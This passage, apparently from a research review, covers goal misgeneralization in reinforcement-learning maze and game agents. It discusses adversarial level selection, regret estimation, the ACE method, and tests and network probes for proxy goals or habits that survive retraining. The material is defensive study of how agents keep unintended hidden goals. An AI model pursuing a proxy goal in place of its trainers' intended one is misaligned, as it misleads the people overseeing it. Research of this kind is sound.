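| 0.01% | 1,500 million | 1,200 | Extra training helped little |

The last two rows come from a follow-up in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for longer, with three random seeds per setting. They report diminishing returns from extra training at low α. But even the longest run at α = 0.01% contained fewer distinguishing levels than the run that failed at 0.1%, so we would expect little improvement if the number of such levels mattered more than their share. That explanation fits the free-energy calculation, in which the required number rises only slowly as the levels become rarer. Reaching 16,000 distinguishing levels at α = 0.01% would take about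 20 billion steps, which is a good reason to search for them deliberately instead of relying on chance.

The number of distinguishing levels needed still differs between games. By the same count, 10% is about 160,000 distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and about 310,000 in Keys and Chests. In CoinRun, the agent improved with perhaps 2,000 different distinguishing levels, although it met them repeatedly.

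Finally, the researchers measured success differently. Langosco and colleagues report a large improvement at 2%, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for the point below which performance starts to fall. The second standard is stricter and would tend to give a larger dose for the same game. Even a good average can hide consistent failures. In Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent per setting in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with a higher α found the cheese in more positions, but some agents kept missing it in certain ones. A trainer who needs the habit gone in every situation should therefore treat these doses as lower limits.

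### Learning from levels without rewards

All of these experiments gave the agent a correct reward in the contrary levels. Armstrong and colleagues' method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), instead gives the agent levels with the coin in random places without ever telling it whether it has earned a reward there.

The agent first trains in ordinary levels and records which situations brought a reward. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mainly by moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compares these images with the earlier ones and produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the original rewards. One amounts to reaching the right end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

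Images alone can't determine which candidate function is correct, so a person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each and picks the correct function. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function to calculate its rewards. A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two functions.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
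|---|---|---|
| Program that always moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

In the level where the standard agent was stuck against the wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. One human judgement seems to have replaced the rewards from thousands of contrary levels. That would be valuable where trainers can set up a situation but can't score it reliably. The prudent version is a less attractive remedy for habits, because half of its reward still comes from running right.

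Armstrong and colleagues tested their own proprietary method and describe it only in outline, so outsiders can't easily rebuild it from the paper. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the scores don't separate misses caused by monsters from misses caused by the wrong goal. The paper also doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards for randomly placed coins and tested on the same 50,000 levels, which would have shown how much the lack of those rewards lowered ACE's score.

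The method also depends on the intended goal being among the candidates. A person can easily check this when the candidates are a coin and a wall. But some of the agents that confused colour with shape seem to have followed a single colour channel, and a person comparing two pictures might not notice that neither candidate was the intended goal.

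## Letting an adversary choose the training levels

When distinguishing levels are very rare, an agent trained on random levels may need billions of steps to meet enough of them. Adversarial environment design searches for them instead. The adversary obtains candidate levels and estimates the agent's regret in each. In the most common versions, it keeps the levels with the highest regret in a buffer, and the agent trains on levels drawn from it. As the agent improves, its regret in the stored levels falls, and levels with higher regret replace them.

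In theory, an agent that nearly minimizes its worst-case regret does almost as well as possible in every level the adversary can pick. In practice, regret is hard to calculate because it depends on the best possible return, which the trainer usually doesn't know. Methods differ mainly in how they find candidate levels and how they estimate that return.

### A second agent as the yardstick

The approach goes back to Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A trainer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm fills them in. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks at once. The protagonist is the agent the trainer wants to improve, the antagonist is another agent with the same task, and the adversary builds the levels. Each round has four steps:

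1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the walls, one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If the antagonist's best return is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the adversary's reward is the difference, 0.7. If walls cut off the goal, both agents get 0 and so does the adversary, so it gains nothing by building impossible mazes. Faster solutions get a higher return, so the difference is largest in the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, which gives the adversary a reason to start with easy mazes. Once the protagonist can solve those, the adversary has to build harder ones.

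Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes. In one, Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose adversary minimized their return and 0% for agents trained with domain randomization. In a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. These tests measured navigation skill, not whether the agents had learned the intended goal.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that the protagonist minimizes worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist. Training may never reach such an equilibrium. The regret estimate can also miss a habit that the protagonist and antagonist share. If both agents run to the corner of a maze and miss the cheese, their returns are equal and the estimated regret is 0.

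### Replaying the worst levels

Learning to build levels is hard. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that PAIRED did badly in a car-racing game. The adversary settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove poorly even on easy tracks. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later made PAIRED competitive again, partly by rewarding all three networks for keeping their behaviour varied.

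Jiang and colleagues' own solution was to stop teaching the adversary to build levels. In robust prioritized level replay (robust PLR), a generator produces levels at random and the adversary only selects among them. At each turn the algorithm does one of two things:

- It generates new levels, runs the agent in them without updating it, estimates the regret, and stores the levels that score high enough.
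- It draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them, and updates their scores.

An older version of the method also trained the agent on the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that this weakens the guarantee. If a share *p* of training comes from replayed levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to 2 × (1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9 the excess is at most 0.2, but at *p* = 0.5 the bound is 1, which the excess could never pass anyway. Training only on replayed levels removes the excess. In the racing game, robust PLR did better than the older version on new tracks, using half as many updates. In mazes, both versions did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion.

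The scores come from one of two estimates. The first, positive value loss, compares each run's results with the critic's predictions and averages only the amounts by which the results were better. The second, MaxMC, subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Positive value loss seems poorly suited to finding a bad habit, because when a mouse's critic predicts a reward at the corner and the cheese isn't there, the result is worse than predicted and the formula discards the difference.

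### A rare level in a small buffer

An invented example shows how selection makes a rare kind of level more common in training. The generator puts the cheese away from the corner in 1 level out of 100. The buffer has room for five levels and has so far kept one of these rare ones, level A. The mouse always heads for the corner.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the formula for the chance of drawing each level:

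*P* = (1 − ρ) × *P*(score) + ρ × *P*(age)

*P*(age) gives more weight to levels whose scores are old, because the agent has changed since the algorithm last scored those levels. When the method ranks levels by regret, *P*(score) is proportional to (1/rank) to the power of 1/β. The table uses ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the values Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose for their experiments, and assumes all the scores are equally old.

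| Level | Cheese | Best possible return | Mouse's average return | Regret | Chance of being drawn next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Away from the corner | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 91.9% |
| B | In the corner, long route | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 2.1% |
| C | In the corner | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 2.0% |
| D | In the corner | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 2.0% |
| E | In the corner | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 2.0% |

A kind of level that makes up 1% of the generator's output now gets about 92% of the training. Once the mouse has learned to find the cheese in level A and its regret there drops to 0.05, level B ranks highest and gets the 92% instead. If the mouse has only memorized a route through level A, the next level with moved cheese will again produce high regret and enter the buffer.

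The example assumes that the algorithm has access to the best possible return. If it relied on the mouse's own record instead, and the mouse had never found the cheese in level A, its estimate for level A would be 0 − 0 = 0, and that level would rank last.

### Editing levels as well as selecting them

Robust PLR has to wait for the generator to produce a useful level. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) points out that useful levels become harder to find this way as levels gain more adjustable features, and as the agent improves and fewer random levels challenge it. The paper's method, ACCEL, therefore adds an editing step. After training the agent on a level from the buffer, it makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing walls, and measures the agent's regret on the result. If the regret is high, the edited level goes into the buffer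 too.

ACCEL assumes that a small change to a high-regret level usually gives another high-regret level. Starting from empty rooms, it built mazes with more walls and longer routes than the other methods did. Its agents solved nearly all of the test mazes by the paper's summary measure, while agents trained with robust PLR solved fewer than 80%.

Editing a rare distinguishing level works like copying it. One level with the cheese away from the corner can become dozens, with different walls and starting points but the cheese in the same place.

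### The test on goal misgeneralization

These methods were meant to produce more skilful agents, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether they also prevent goal misgeneralization. They compared domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL in their three mouse games, varying α, the share of distinguishing levels in the generator's output. Every method had the same number of training steps. The buffer held 4,096 levels. Each ACCEL edit made 12 small changes to a level without changing the cheese or the numbers of keys and chests.

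They paired both adversarial methods with two regret estimators. The max-latest estimator needs no special knowledge of the game:

estimated regret = highest return ever recorded in the level − average return of the current policy

The oracle-latest estimator replaces the first term with the true maximum:

estimated regret = highest return any policy can achieve − average return of the current policy

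In the cheese games, a shortest-path algorithm finds the true maximum return, which is 0.999 to the power of *d* − 1 when the cheese is *d* steps away. In Keys and Chests, the program checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects in each level. Trainers rarely have such an oracle outside simple games, so results obtained with one show what the methods could do with a near-perfect estimate.

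The adversary picked distinguishing levels at a higher rate than the generator produced them in every setting except Keys and Chests with the max-latest estimator. Distinguishing levels still made up a smaller share of its picks as α fell, so the adversary reduced the effect of their rarity but did not remove it.

In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization needed α of about 10% to produce agents that went to the cheese. Both adversarial methods did so at 1% with either estimator, and some combinations worked at lower values. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. At that rate, ACCEL's generator would produce only about 16 distinguishing levels in 200 million training steps, so nearly all the contrary experience must have come from replays and edited copies.

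The adversarial methods took almost twice as much computing time because they also run the agent in levels it doesn't train on. This extra time doesn't explain their advantage, since in Cheese on a Dish, even 1,500 million steps of domain randomization did not match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

In another corner maze experiment, the cheese in distinguishing levels could appear only within a square around the corner. Domain randomization failed for every size of square. The adversarial methods again increased the share of distinguishing levels, and in some cases their agents learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, agents trained with the more advanced methods found it in more positions, but some still failed to find it in certain positions.

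Another adversary chose levels for low return instead of high regret. For most values of α, about 80% of its buffer consisted of levels where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, compared with 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. The agents didn't learn to play even those ordinary levels well.

### Levels the adversary can't find

Robust PLR can replay only levels the generator has produced, so it has no distinguishing levels to select at α = 0 and few at very low α. With the replay rate in these experiments, it examined roughly 3.1 million candidates over 200 million training steps. At α = 1%, about 31,000 of them were distinguishing, enough to fill the buffer several times over. At 0.01% there were about 310, and at 0.001% about 31. When distinguishing levels are this rare, they may also share features, such as cheese near one wall, that let the agent learn a narrower rule than the trainer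 intended.

Edits can help at α = 0, but only if they are able to create distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four kinds:

| Kind of edit | What happens to the cheese in the corner maze | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (the main experiments) | It stays where it is | Copies rare levels well but can't create the first one |
| Constant | It moves to a random place with probability α, otherwise to the corner | Less robust than identity |
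| Binomial | It stays put in about 35% of edits, otherwise as for constant | In between |
| Unrestricted | It always moves to a random place | Fills the buffer with distinguishing levels even at α = 0 |

The constant edit did worse than the identity edit, even though only the constant edit can create distinguishing levels. At α = 1%, the constant edit moves the cheese back to the corner in 99% of the copies it makes of a distinguishing level. Reliably copying a rare distinguishing level seems to matter more than having a small chance of creating one.

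The success at α = 0 depended on someone writing an edit that moves the cheese. With that edit, an adversary can reach plenty of distinguishing levels, whatever the generator produces. The trainer needs to make the cheese's position adjustable, but doesn't need to know that the mouse prefers the corner. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about skill, warning that their methods can't be expected to prepare an agent for new situations if the adjustable features don't cover the differences that matter there.

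### When the regret estimate is wrong

The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than plain domain randomization. A distinguishing level has 10 keys but only 3 chests, so the agent rarely does very well in one by luck. The highest recorded return is therefore too low, and the estimator underestimates regret.

Suppose the agent averages 0.8 chests in a distinguishing level and has never opened more than 1. Its estimated regret is 0.2, but a perfect agent would open 3, so the true regret is about 2.2. In an ordinary level with 10 chests and 3 keys, the agent averages 2.5 and has once opened all 3 that the keys allow, so its estimated regret is 0.5, which is correct. The adversary prefers the ordinary level because 0.5 is higher than 0.2, even though the true regret is much higher in the distinguishing level. ACCEL makes the error worse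 by filling the buffer with copies of the ordinary level. The same bias affected Robust PLR less. With the oracle, ACCEL solved the problem even at the lowest α, so the failure came from the estimate and not the editing.

*No Regrets* (2024), which uses a robot navigation task, also attributes the weak results of environment design to poor regret estimates. It proposes choosing levels by learnability, which is *p* × (1 − *p*) for an agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts. This favours levels the agent sometimes solves. Agents trained this way did about as well as others on average over all levels, but better on the levels where agents struggled most. Only training with perfect regret, which scored levels by 1 − *p* and sampled only solvable ones, matched them. Without the restriction to solvable levels, impossible levels scored highest and the agents did badly.

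Learnability could be a poor guide to an entrenched habit, however:

| Success rate in a solvable level (*p*) | Regret (1 − *p*) | Learnability (*p* × (1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A mouse that always runs to the corner has a success rate near 0 in distinguishing levels, where the cheese is somewhere else. Those levels come first when levels are selected by regret, but last when they are selected by learnability. Selection by learnability might still break the habit if the mouse sometimes stumbles on the cheese, since its success rate would rise and those levels would rank higher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested selection by learnability against goal misgeneralization.

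*TRACED* (2025) tries to repair the estimate instead. It adds to positive value loss a term for how badly a model of the environment predicts what happens next:

estimated regret = positive value loss + *w* × prediction error

The paper proves that a suitable weight *w* gives a tighter limit on how far the estimate can be from the true regret. A tighter limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error on any given level, and the ideal *w* depends on constants that a trainer would have to guess. The added term may also do little for habits. Moving the cheese changes where the reward is, but the mouse still moves through the maze the same way, so a distinguishing level isn't necessarily harder to predict.

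Training may not converge even with a perfect estimate. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) gives the adversary a fixed list of levels and lets it adjust the probability of each one. By having the agent's policy and these probabilities change at different speeds, the paper can prove that training finds an approximate solution under certain assumptions about the network and the environment. The proof doesn't cover a distinguishing level that isn't on the list.

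Training can also stall if some levels require a guess, as with the two identical doors. According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, the adversary then picks only levels where regret can't fall, so a habit could survive in the other levels. The paper's refined objective is meant to keep the agent improving on those too.

### Do stronger systems make stronger adversaries?

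Many safety methods become harder to apply as AI systems grow more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that this one could improve, because a more capable adversary would be better at finding or constructing the rare situations where an agent goes wrong. Their results partly support this. With the oracle, replacing robust PLR with the more flexible ACCEL made agents more robust. But with the max-latest estimator in Keys and Chests, ACCEL did more damage than robust PLR, because the estimator led it to look for the wrong levels.

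A capable agent might also improve the estimates, since it would reach high returns by chance more often and so better show what returns are possible. This could matter a good deal outside games. An adversary could rewrite tasks for a language-model agent much as ACCEL edits mazes, but the best possible result of a negotiation or a research project can't be computed with an algorithm, as the shortest path through a maze can.

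A wrong reward is a more serious problem, because the adversary magnifies it just as it does a rare distinguishing level. Suppose a programming error in 1 level out of 10,000 rewards the mouse for reaching the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Under domain randomization, a mouse that always goes to the cheese loses at most 0.0001 of its average return, and the error will probably have no effect. Under adversarial selection, the same mouse appears to have a regret of 1 in the faulty level, so that level goes to the top of the buffer. At the settings in the five-level example, the faulty level would get about 92% of the training and teach the mouse to run to the corner. A stronger adversary would find more such errors.

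Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels. A simpler precaution would be to have a person inspect the highest-ranked levels before the agent trains on them. Robust PLR makes this possible because it scores new levels before using them for training. In a maze, the reviewer can see at a glance whether the reward is in the right place. If the task is to write a long report or manage a budget, the reviewer's judgment of an unusual case may be no more reliable than the reward.

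## Tests of what retrained game agents pursue instead

An agent that does well on levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one has stopped relying on that proxy, but it may have switched to another that those levels also reward. Elliott and colleagues' mice learned for a time to take cheese only if it lay on the way to the corner. Langosco and colleagues' mice kept favouring the corner when the cheese moved only slightly away from it. To find such substitutes, researchers give a trained agent choices that its training did not settle, such as a choice between two objects that each share one feature with the object rewarded in training.

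### Lines, gems and colours

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then tested them in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents took the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs in which the only way to the gem led through the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the maze image before the agent sees it erased the line in about half of the levels but the gem in only about a fifth. In many runs, the agent may have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

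The researchers redrew the gem and the red line so that both were always visible, then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most agents still strongly preferred the gem, although several had no preference.

Suppose a trainer adds levels where a red line earns the reward and a yellow gem doesn't, and the agent soon chooses the red line every time. It may have learned to seek lines, or to seek whatever contains the least green, since yellow on a screen is partly green. Both rules earn the reward in the new levels, and also in the old ones, where a yellow line is the only object. The added levels broke the link between yellow and reward but left a different link between colour and reward. A choice between a yellow line and a red gem would separate the two rules, because the colour rule picks the gem.

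Listing all such rules in advance is hard. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one colour channel. They expected no misgeneralization, but when they offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem, and the researchers don't know why.

### Retraining on a second object

Brown and Young studied many more combinations. They trained 298 agents with PPO in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then another. For 108 agents, the rewarded object was the only one in the maze. The others also trained with a distractor, a second object that earned nothing.

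The tests added one colour (green) and two shapes (circles and hollow diamonds) that no agent had met in training. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs. Brown and Young put every agent in mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players, summarize each agent's choices. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the agent picks the higher-scoring object. Reaching neither object is treated as a third option with a score of 0, so the agent usually ignores objects with negative scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were thus fairly coherent, even among objects they had never trained on.

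Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour, the opposite of the yellow-gem result, possibly because the objects were larger. Brown and Young drew each object on 16 by 16 pixels, whereas the line and gem in the largest of the original mazes covered at most about four pixels of the agent's image, too few to show a shape clearly. The effect also varied between individual shapes and colours. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest effect.

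Among the agents trained without distractors, the second stage of training had several effects:

- **Old features kept their pull.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. The same held on average when Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first object.
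- **A shared feature blocked a new one.** If both objects were red, the second stage strengthened the attraction to red. The agent learned much less about the second object's shape than it would have without the first stage.
- **Order mattered if the objects shared a feature.** The same two objects in reverse order could leave the agent with different preferences. Without a shared feature, order made little difference.

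In the training records, an agent's reward usually dropped when the object changed and then recovered quickly. In some cases it didn't drop, because the new object had a feature the agent already sought. This may explain why blocking occurs, since training does little to teach an agent anything else about the object if it succeeds from the start.

### A worked example with two red objects

Brown and Young built a model that predicts these effects from the training history alone. In simplified form, it gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value *v* is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the maze contains one object, the probability that the agent goes to it is

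*P* = exp(*v*) / (1 + exp(*v*))

Simulated training changes the values in whichever direction increases *P*, with a small bonus for random behaviour. The setting τ controls the size of this bonus, and learning stops when *v* reaches 1/τ.

Suppose τ is 0.5, so learning stops at *v* = 2. All values start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 1 each. If the trainer then switches to a red cross, the red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. It needs only 1 more, so red and cross each gain 0.5. Diamond stays at 1 because no diamonds appear in the second stage.

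| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross with a red diamond as distractor | about 1.4 | about −0.5 | about 1.9 |

Suppose the agent in the second row is offered a blue diamond and a blue cross. If blue is worth 0, the model predicts that the agent goes to the diamond about 51% of the time and to the cross about 31%, even though it had most recently trained on crosses. The trainer would not see this preference in the second-stage mazes, where the agent reliably reaches the red cross.

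Brown and Young point out that the arithmetic resembles the standard model of how animals learn about signals. Red keeps the agent from fully learning about crosses, just as the extinction box in that model keeps an animal from fully unlearning its fear of a tone.

### What distractors change

A distractor makes the second stage a form of decorrelating training, because the agent now forfeits its reward if it goes to the old object. In the model, each update raises the weight on the rewarded object's features in proportion to the chance that the agent fails to choose that object, and lowers the weight on the distractor's features in proportion to the chance that the agent chooses the distractor.

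If the agent that has learned to seek red diamonds is put in a maze with a rewarded red cross and an unrewarded red diamond, the cross starts with a value of 1 and the diamond with 2. The agent therefore goes to the cross about 24% of the time, to the diamond 67%, and to neither 9%. The first update raises the value of the cross shape by an amount proportional to 0.76 (1 − 0.24) and lowers the value of the diamond shape by 0.67 on the same scale. Both objects are red, so the two changes nearly cancel and the value of red rises by only 0.09.

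The last row of the table shows that by the end of training, contrary experience has removed the attraction to diamonds, not just outweighed it, and crosses have become the strongest feature. But red is still worth about 1.4, so the agent would probably also go to a red ring. The cross and the distractor were both red, so approaching red things never lost the agent a reward that approaching crosses would have earned. To remove the attraction to red as well, the trainer would have to reward crosses of other colours, or add red distractors to mazes with a blue cross.

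In the model, unlearning also slows as it succeeds. At the end of the example, the agent goes to the distractor in only about 8% of runs, so it rarely has the experience that would lower the value of diamonds further.

These figures come from the simplified model, not from Brown and Young's agents. Brown and Young excluded every agent trained with a distractor from their measurements of persistence and blocking, so the evidence on distractors is indirect. It comes from how well the full model, fitted only to agents trained without distractors, predicts the choices of agents trained with them.

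### Predicting new kinds of training

The full model uses 57 fitted settings for all 298 agents. Most of the settings describe how easily the agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. Brown and Young compared the full model with versions that leave out the order of the stages or use only the last stage. The table gives the prediction error, which is 0 when the predicted and observed choices match exactly.

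| Model | Agents held out at random | Fitted to one-stage training, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Remembers only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Guesses at random | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The full model did about as well on agents trained with distractors as on agents held out at random, which supports how it models the effect of distractors. The version that uses only the last stage did worse, so an earlier stage must still have influenced at least some of the agents trained with distractors.

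Predictions for two-stage training were less accurate when the model had data only from one-stage training, but their error was still about half that of random guessing. Ignoring the order of training reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Order effects account for only a small part of the differences between agents, and Brown and Young concede that their model may not capture them fully.

A trainer could use such a model to choose distractors before retraining an agent, but the model would first have to work in other settings. Brown and Young tested only one learning method and one network design in one kind of maze, with at most two stages. They also suggest that much longer training might reduce the influence of early goals.

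### Objects that never appeared in training

Retraining on a second object tended to widen the range of objects an agent pursued. Agents trained on a larger number of different features pursued more of the 24 test objects, although most agents still ignored most objects. If a trainer replaces one goal with another without penalizing the old one, the agent may therefore pursue both, along with some things that resemble either.

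The networks seem to have grouped shapes by whether they were filled in, not by their outline as a person might expect. In the fitted model, training on diamonds raised the value of circles about a third as much as it raised the value of diamonds, but hardly changed the value of hollow diamonds. Training on rings raised the value of hollow diamonds more than that of circles. A trainer who penalized diamonds could easily be wrong to assume that the penalty also covered hollow diamonds.

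These objects were ends, and none of them helped the agent reach another. The experiments don't show whether an agent that has stopped collecting useless keys would also stop collecting a different useless tool. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing a means, though its agents were not retrained. A language-model agent had to cross a small grid world. When it needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. In another layout the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. When there were two paths and the useless key lay on one of them, the rate rose to 67.3%. If the paths were otherwise equally good, chance alone would produce a rate of 50%. Because the rate varied between layouts, a single test level is a poor basis for judging an agent's interest in a means.

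### Telling the possibilities apart

An agent that behaves well after decorrelating training might be pursuing the intended goal. It might instead be following a narrower proxy that the new levels still reward, or it might have kept a habit that would return in other settings.

The forum discussion *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists rival goals for Shah and colleagues' apple-and-shield game that help to show the difference. Along with "collect shields while monsters exist", the agent could have learned "collect exactly five shields, then apples", since its levels started with five monsters. Suppose trainers retrain the shield-collecting agent on long episodes, and it now leaves shields alone once the monsters are gone. The following tests would give different results:

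| Test level | Intended goal: shields only while monsters remain | Narrower proxy: five shields, then apples | Context-gated habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five monsters, as in retraining | Stops when the monsters are gone | Stops at five shields | Stops when the monsters are gone |
| Ten monsters | Goes on past five | Stops at five | Goes on past five |
| No monsters, familiar background | Takes none | Takes five | Takes none |
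| No monsters, new background | Takes none | Takes five | Takes every shield it can |

The test in the top row can't distinguish between them, although it is the one a trainer would most naturally run. The test in the last row resembles the renewal tests on rats. Testing on one new background isn't enough, because the habit may depend on some other feature, such as the size of the grid.

Each test also needs a check for accidents and a check for lost skills. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze, an agent heading for the yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference. They checked skill by counting the steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and about 96 for a random one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked skill by also scoring the agent on the proxy's own reward, since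 an agent that has lost its skills should do badly on both scores.

Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal check. They calculate how probable an agent's path through a grid would be if it were heading for a particular square, average this over all possible squares, and compare the result with the path's probability under simple rules that react only to the square ahead. In tests on paths they had constructed, those that led to the prize's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for those that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The same calculation can rank the possible goals, but it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

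Test results apply only to the network that was tested, however thorough the tests are. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, and only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If 1 training run in 500 produces such an agent, a trainer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with a single seed, so their averages are informative about typical agents but provide little information about rare ones. Trainers should therefore repeat the tests whenever they retrain a network with a new seed, even if nothing else has changed.

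## Measurements inside the network: is the habit removed or outweighed?

Behavioural tests can show that a retrained agent no longer follows its old habit in the levels tested, but the habit may still be present in the network's weights and return in another level. Brown and Young found signs of this in agents that were still somewhat drawn to features of their first object after retraining, but they inferred it from the agents' choices. Other researchers have looked for leftover habits more directly, by reading or altering the numbers inside a network, or by measuring how fast it relearns old behaviour.

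### Two networks that behave alike

Suppose a mouse reaches a fork in a maze where one path leads to cheese and the other to the corner. Its network gives each path a score, and the mouse takes the cheese path with probability

exp(cheese score) / (exp(cheese score) + exp(corner score))

| Network | Corner score | Cheese score | Chance of taking the cheese path | Chance of taking the corner path if an edit sets the cheese score to 0 |
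|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Retrained, habit outweighed | 2 | 6 | 98% | 88% |
| Retrained, habit removed | 0 | 4 | 98% | 50% |

The two retrained mice in this invented example make the same choices, and only the edit reveals a difference between them. If training has removed a habit, no internal edit, new prompt or brief retraining should bring it back faster than the network first learned it. If training has only outweighed the habit, at least one of these should.

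When comparing how fast networks learn a corner habit, a network with similar skills that never had the habit is a better control than an untrained one. A retrained mouse already knows how to get through a maze, so it would pick up the habit faster than an untrained network even if no trace of the old habit remained. Experiments on relearning in rats have the same problem.

If one attempt to revive the habit beats this control, that is good evidence that training didn't completely remove the habit. Failed attempts are weaker evidence for removal, because the researcher may have tried the wrong edit or prompt.

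### Reading, editing and retraining a network

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce for a given input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those activations, such as where the cheese is. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but a powerful enough probe might have computed the answer itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks for this in an agent that plays a box-pushing game. The paper compares probes that use the agent's activations with probes that use only the raw game observations.

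An activation edit can show whether the network uses the information a probe detects, which the probe alone can't show. The researcher changes some of the activations while the network is running and checks whether its behaviour changes. Researchers can also retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's features into an output, while keeping the earlier layers fixed. If that is enough to change the behaviour, the earlier layers already contained what the new behaviour needed.

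Measuring how quickly a network relearns something can reveal traces of earlier training that nobody knows how to read directly. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies this test to speech networks that trained on one language and then switched to another, like a child adopted abroad. The researchers retrained the networks on the first language and counted the steps needed to reach a set accuracy. The "adoptee" networks needed fewer steps than comparison networks. To find the source of this advantage, the researchers swapped groups of layers between the two kinds of network and measured relearning again.

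### A maze network with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published the most detailed internal study of a network with a corner habit, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They examined one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze.

In 5,239 test mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered as well as walking distance, although only walking distance affects the reward. The cheese therefore seemed to attract the mouse more when it looked close.

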